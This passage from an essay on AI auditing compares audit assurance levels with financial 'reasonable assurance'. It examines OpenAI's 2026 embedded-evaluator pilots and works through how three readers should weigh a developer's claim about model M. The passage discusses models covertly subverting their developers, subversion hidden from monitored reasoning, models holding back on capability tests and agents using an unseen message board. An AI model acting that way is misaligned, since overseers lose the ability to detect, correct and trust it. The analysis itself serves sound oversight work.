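At AAL-1, M's auditor would run its own tests but largely take the developer's log and descriptions on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the 300 attempts and check that customers are using the model the testers examined. At AAL-3, auditors could still be wrong if the developer had tampered with the auditors' monitoring, so Brundage and colleagues say that someone who expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat would not rely on these audits when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other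 may cheat, and might be needed to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

They also warn auditors against drawing conclusions about a whole company from one product. M's public version might be well protected while staff use an internal version with no filter and wider permissions.

### Reasonable assurance

Under the international auditing standards, financial auditors give "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of assurance, that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. According to the standards, even a properly planned and performed audit may miss a material misstatement, and auditors are more likely to miss fraud than honest error because people who commit fraud try to hide it. In a cheaper review, accountants give only limited assurance and report that nothing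 has come to their attention to suggest a problem. Brundage and colleagues use the same form in their sample conclusion for AAL-1, in which the auditors report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

Reasonable assurance is close to the majority's idea of justified belief. An auditor's clean opinion can be justified but false, so a missed fraud does not prove that the audit was bad. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before 1.9 billion euros was found to be missing in 2020. Much of the criticism concerned EY's reported failure to ask a bank directly whether it held the money.

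A financial auditor can check a company's cash balance with its bank, but nobody outside the developer holds a separate record of what M can do, so M's assessor has to reproduce the evidence or trust the developer's copy. Accountants also have agreed ways to decide which errors are material, whereas AI auditors haven't yet agreed on how much a model can change before they must examine it again. A developer that uses the accounting phrase "reasonable assurance" for its own safety claim is claiming a standard that auditors of AI models can't yet meet.

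### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Anthropic had already pledged this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in response. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

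| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |
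| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's work is the closest to a test of a safety case. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi reproduces the four claims it will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, which means undermining the company's efforts to align or control them.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
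3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The third claim is the most direct because it concerns what models did rather than what they would do. A single counterexample would refute it. Supporting it requires searching a great many records of internal use, and the result is only as reliable as the fourth claim. If a model can subvert controls without leaving a trace in its reasoning, a search of that reasoning will find nothing whether or not the model did so.

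Apollo will work within limits. Its staff may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they confirm it independently. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

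Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. In Apollo's view, some of the most severe risks may arise while models are used only internally.

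For outsiders, the most valuable terms in an agreement between a developer and an evaluator may be those that let the evaluator disclose the conditions it worked under. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group may publicly describe the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Readers will still not see the withheld information, but they will know when OpenAI has refused to share something and can count the refusal against its claims.

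### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics compare these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". The July attack supports her point, since the leaders who restarted OpenAI's tests didn't know about the agents' message board. An assessor with access to Slack might have found out by reading the right channel, but one limited to approved interviewees would have needed the list to include someone who knew.

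OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on the outside investigation of the attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was how they had shared information in an outside collaboration, and the firings may make other employees wary of talking to assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. The newsletter also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate.

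OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the list. It also says it gives assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Some of the restrictions have ordinary explanations, since an outsider with unlimited access could leak information useful to competitors or thieves. But the need for restrictions was just as clear in September, when Altman made the promise.

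The disagreement became public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report an inconclusive result.

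If Meinke is right, Apollo could examine the first claim for one training stage but would have little evidence for the third, about internal use. Even Chen describes access only to a training run. The pilots offer more than AAL-1, because assessors see training records and internal tests, but they fall short of AAL-2 in time or breadth. An AAL-3 auditor would have the authority to examine any area of concern, which is closer to what "employee-like access" suggested.

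Anthropic's pledge came first and was as broad as Altman's, and Amodei has since called for a law requiring embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Such a law would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, so the call is more than a gesture. Anthropic also has some record of sharing material with evaluators, since it gave METR an unredacted draft of its 2025 sabotage report. But a pledge leaves out the details that have caused trouble at OpenAI, such as who approves the interviewees and who can remove a paragraph. Outsiders should judge Anthropic's commitment by those details, preferably as its evaluators describe them.

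### Three readers of M's announcement

A regulator, a business customer and a member of the public all read that M failed 300 attempts and cannot carry out a damaging attack without expert help. They should not all respond the same way. The sums of money below are invented, and the last column is *L*/(*L* + *G*).

| Decision | Gain if the claim is true | Loss if it is false | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
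| Regulator approves M now instead of waiting for more evidence | $50 million | $5 billion | 99% |
| Business gives M full access to its files and systems | $200,000 | $2 million | 91% |
| Business gives M access to a few shared documents | $100,000 | $50,000 | 33% |

The regulator should not accept the claim as it stands. On the earlier figures, and assuming an even chance that M would hold back on the tests if it had the ability, the results leave a 5.8 percent chance that M has it. The regulator can therefore be about 94 percent confident that M lacks the ability, but it needs to be 99 percent confident. A 5.8 percent chance of losing $5 billion is an expected loss of $290 million, so an outside audit costing about a million dollars is worth paying for. The auditor should sample the log and use a check that works even when a model is holding back. If the check would catch half of such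 models and finds nothing, the chance that M has the ability falls to about 3.2 percent, which is still too high.

The regulator could then require a filter that blocks hacking requests. If the filter has a 10 percent chance of failing, whether or not M has the ability, the chance that M has the ability and the filter fails is about 0.3 percent. The regulator can reasonably approve the release, though it would be relying on a different claim from the one in the announcement. It should also demand a separate case for what skilled attackers could do with M's help.

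The announcement is less useful to the business customer, because it concerns what criminals could do with M. The firm wants to know whether M would leak its files or damage its systems while helping the accounts department, and the developer has claimed nothing about that. If the firm's own trial and other customers' experience make it 80 percent confident that M would do neither, it should not give M full access but can reasonably let it work on a few shared documents. It can widen the permissions later if M's record is good, and ask the developer to accept some liability in the contract. Refusing to buy M would not protect the firm from attackers, who can open their own accounts.

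The member of the public knows the least and has no vote on the release. Suppose she also starts with a 10 percent chance that M has the ability, and thinks there is one chance in five that the developer would have made this announcement whatever its tests showed. If M has the ability, the chance of seeing the announcement is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.55 = 0.64$$

and if M lacks it, she would expect the announcement anyway. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so her 10 percent falls to 6.6. She can reasonably say that the claim is probably true, but the announcement is only a small part of her reason for thinking so.

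Little that she does depends on M in particular. Backing up her files and keeping a paper copy of her prescriptions take little effort and make sense whatever M can do, because criminals have other tools. Her hospital's managers have more at stake and should plan as though some model available to attackers can do what the developer says M cannot. A published decision from the regulator, naming the auditor and stating what the auditor saw and what the developer withheld, would give her much better grounds for believing the claim than a second announcement from the developer.
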